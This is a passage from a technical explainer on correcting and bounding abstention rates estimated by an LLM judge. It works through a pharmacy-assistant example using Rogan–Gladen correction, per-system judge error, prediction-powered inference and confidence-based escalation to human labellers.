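- *p* = *sπ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *π*) = (*s* + *c* − 1)*π* + (1 − *c*)

Solving for *π* gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

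- *π* = (*p* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 12.5% of the pharmacy's responses, and that *s* = 0.83 and *c* = 0.9125, which are close to the 8B judge's figures. The numerator is then 0.0375 and the denominator is 0.7425, so the estimated true rate is about 5%.

The estimate looks precise but isn't. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. With *n* judged responses, *m*₁ human-labelled abstentions and *m*₀ other human-labelled responses, its basic form is:

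- *π* ± 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *π*)²*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *π*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)

If the pharmacy judged 1,000 responses and measured the judge's error rates on 60 abstentions and 90 other responses, the confidence interval for the corrected rate would run from 0% to 12% after Lee and colleagues' adjustments for small samples. Nearly nine tenths of the variance comes from the uncertain specificity, so labelling more non-abstentions would narrow the interval, while judging even a million responses would hardly help. Lee and colleagues' allocation rule would divide the 150 labels into about 25 abstentions and 125 non-abstentions. That is less balanced than AGO allows, so a sample designed to test a judge isn't the best one for correcting a rate.

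The pharmacy might get a more precise estimate without the judge. If people labelled 150 random responses and found eight abstentions, the interval would be 3% to 10%, which is narrower than the corrected one. Lee and colleagues work out when a judge is worth using for this purpose, assuming it can label unlimited responses for free. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% when the true rate is 50%, and about 96% when it is 5%. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot preferences was good enough, although GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

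### When the judge errs differently for each system

The correction assumes that the error rates measured on the labelled responses also hold for the responses being corrected. In this invented example, three systems abstain equally often, and the judge finds 83% of the abstentions from each. The judge rarely misreads system B's plain answers as abstentions, but it misreads system C's answers more often because they contain many warnings. The last column applies the specificity measured on system A to all three systems.

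| System | True rate | Judge's specificity | Reported rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0.9125 | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| B | 5% | 0.95 | 8.9% | 0.2% |
| C | 5% | 0.875 | 16.0% | 9.8% |

The correction widens the false gap between B and C from 7 points to almost 10 because it divides the difference by 0.7425. The pharmacy would need to label about 220 non-abstentions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in specificity between B and C.

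*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case in real data. Gemma 3 12B answered biology questions more accurately than Qwen 2.5 7B, by 4.8 percentage points. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma appeared to be 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the apparent gap to 33.0 points, with an interval from 19.4 to 49.3. The judge was hardly better than chance on Gemma's answers, where its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09, compared with 1.38 on Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model produced an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

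Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's *J* (*s* + *c* − 1) for each system and treating a clear difference as a warning. But a shared correction can be wrong even when the values are similar. On maths questions, the difference in *J* between the two models was small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma clearly behind when the two were almost exactly level. One reason is that *J* depends only on the sum of sensitivity and specificity, so it can be the same for two systems even if the judge makes opposite errors on them. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity for another system were 0.9125 and 0.83, the reverse of its values for system A, *J* would be the same, but correcting with system A's values would turn a true rate of 5% into 16%.

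### Combining many automatic labels with a few human ones

*Prediction-powered inference* starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise. People label a random sample of the system's responses, and the judge labels that sample and a much larger set. The estimate is:

- human rate in the sample + *λ* × (judge's rate in the large set − judge's rate in the sample)

The term in brackets shows whether the sample happened to contain unusually many or few responses that the judge flags. In the original version, *λ* is 1. In a refinement called PPI++, *λ* depends on how informative the judge is and approaches zero when the judge is uninformative.

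Suppose people find abstentions in 10 of 200 random responses (5%), while the judge flags 26 of the same 200 (13%). Across 10,000 responses the judge flags 12.5%, so the sample probably contained slightly too many abstentions. With *λ* = 1, the estimate is 4.5%. For a judge with the error rates used above, the best *λ* is about 0.32, which gives 4.8%. The judge improves the estimate modestly, making the 200 human labels about as informative as 260 would be alone.

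This method needs a separate human-labelled sample from each system, but it is usually the safer choice for comparing systems because it doesn't require the judge's error rates to be the same for all of them. In the biology test, it correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 did not include the true value.

The labelled sample must also resemble the full set. Lee and colleagues show that the original version becomes biased when the label's share differs between the two. For example, if a balanced sample contained 30% abstentions, the judge would flag about 31% of it, so the method would subtract one percentage point from the reported 12.5% and return 11.5% instead of the correct 5%. The Rogan–Gladen correction can use a balanced sample, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both sets.

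### Sending uncertain responses to people

All these corrections fix the rate but not the individual labels, which matter if staff follow up on each conversation in which the pharmacy's assistant declined. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) lets a judge decide only when its confidence passes a threshold, chosen so that the judge's decisions match people's at a set rate.

One method estimates confidence by prompting the judge model several times, each time with examples labelled by a different person, and averaging the probabilities it gives to each label. If these simulated annotators disagree, confidence is low. To set the confidence threshold, the method starts with a very strict one and lowers it step by step on a small human-labelled set. At each step it calculates an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement between the judge and humans, and it stops before that limit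 exceeds the target. A cheap model judges first, and cases it is unsure about go to stronger models. If the strongest is also unsure, the system gives no label.

*Trust or Escalate* includes a test on choices between two summaries. The table shows what share of the cases the judges could decide at each target:

| Target agreement with people | Cases decided by the judges |
|---|---|
| 70% | 96.0% |
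| 80% | 77.9% |
| 90% | 55.7% |
| 95% | 28.9% |

At the 90% target, the method reached the required agreement in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Choosing GPT-4's threshold by its measured agreement alone, without the upper limit, succeeded in only 47.5%.

For abstention labels, the pharmacy should set one threshold for responses that the judge flags as abstentions and another for the rest. With a single threshold, a judge that confidently labels every response "not an abstention" meets a 90% target when 5% of responses are abstentions, even though it finds none of them.

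The abstention rate has to include the undecided responses, since many of them will be hedges. If the judges decided 55.7% of 10,000 responses, people would have to read the other 4,430. If that is too many, they can label a random tenth of them and count each label ten times.
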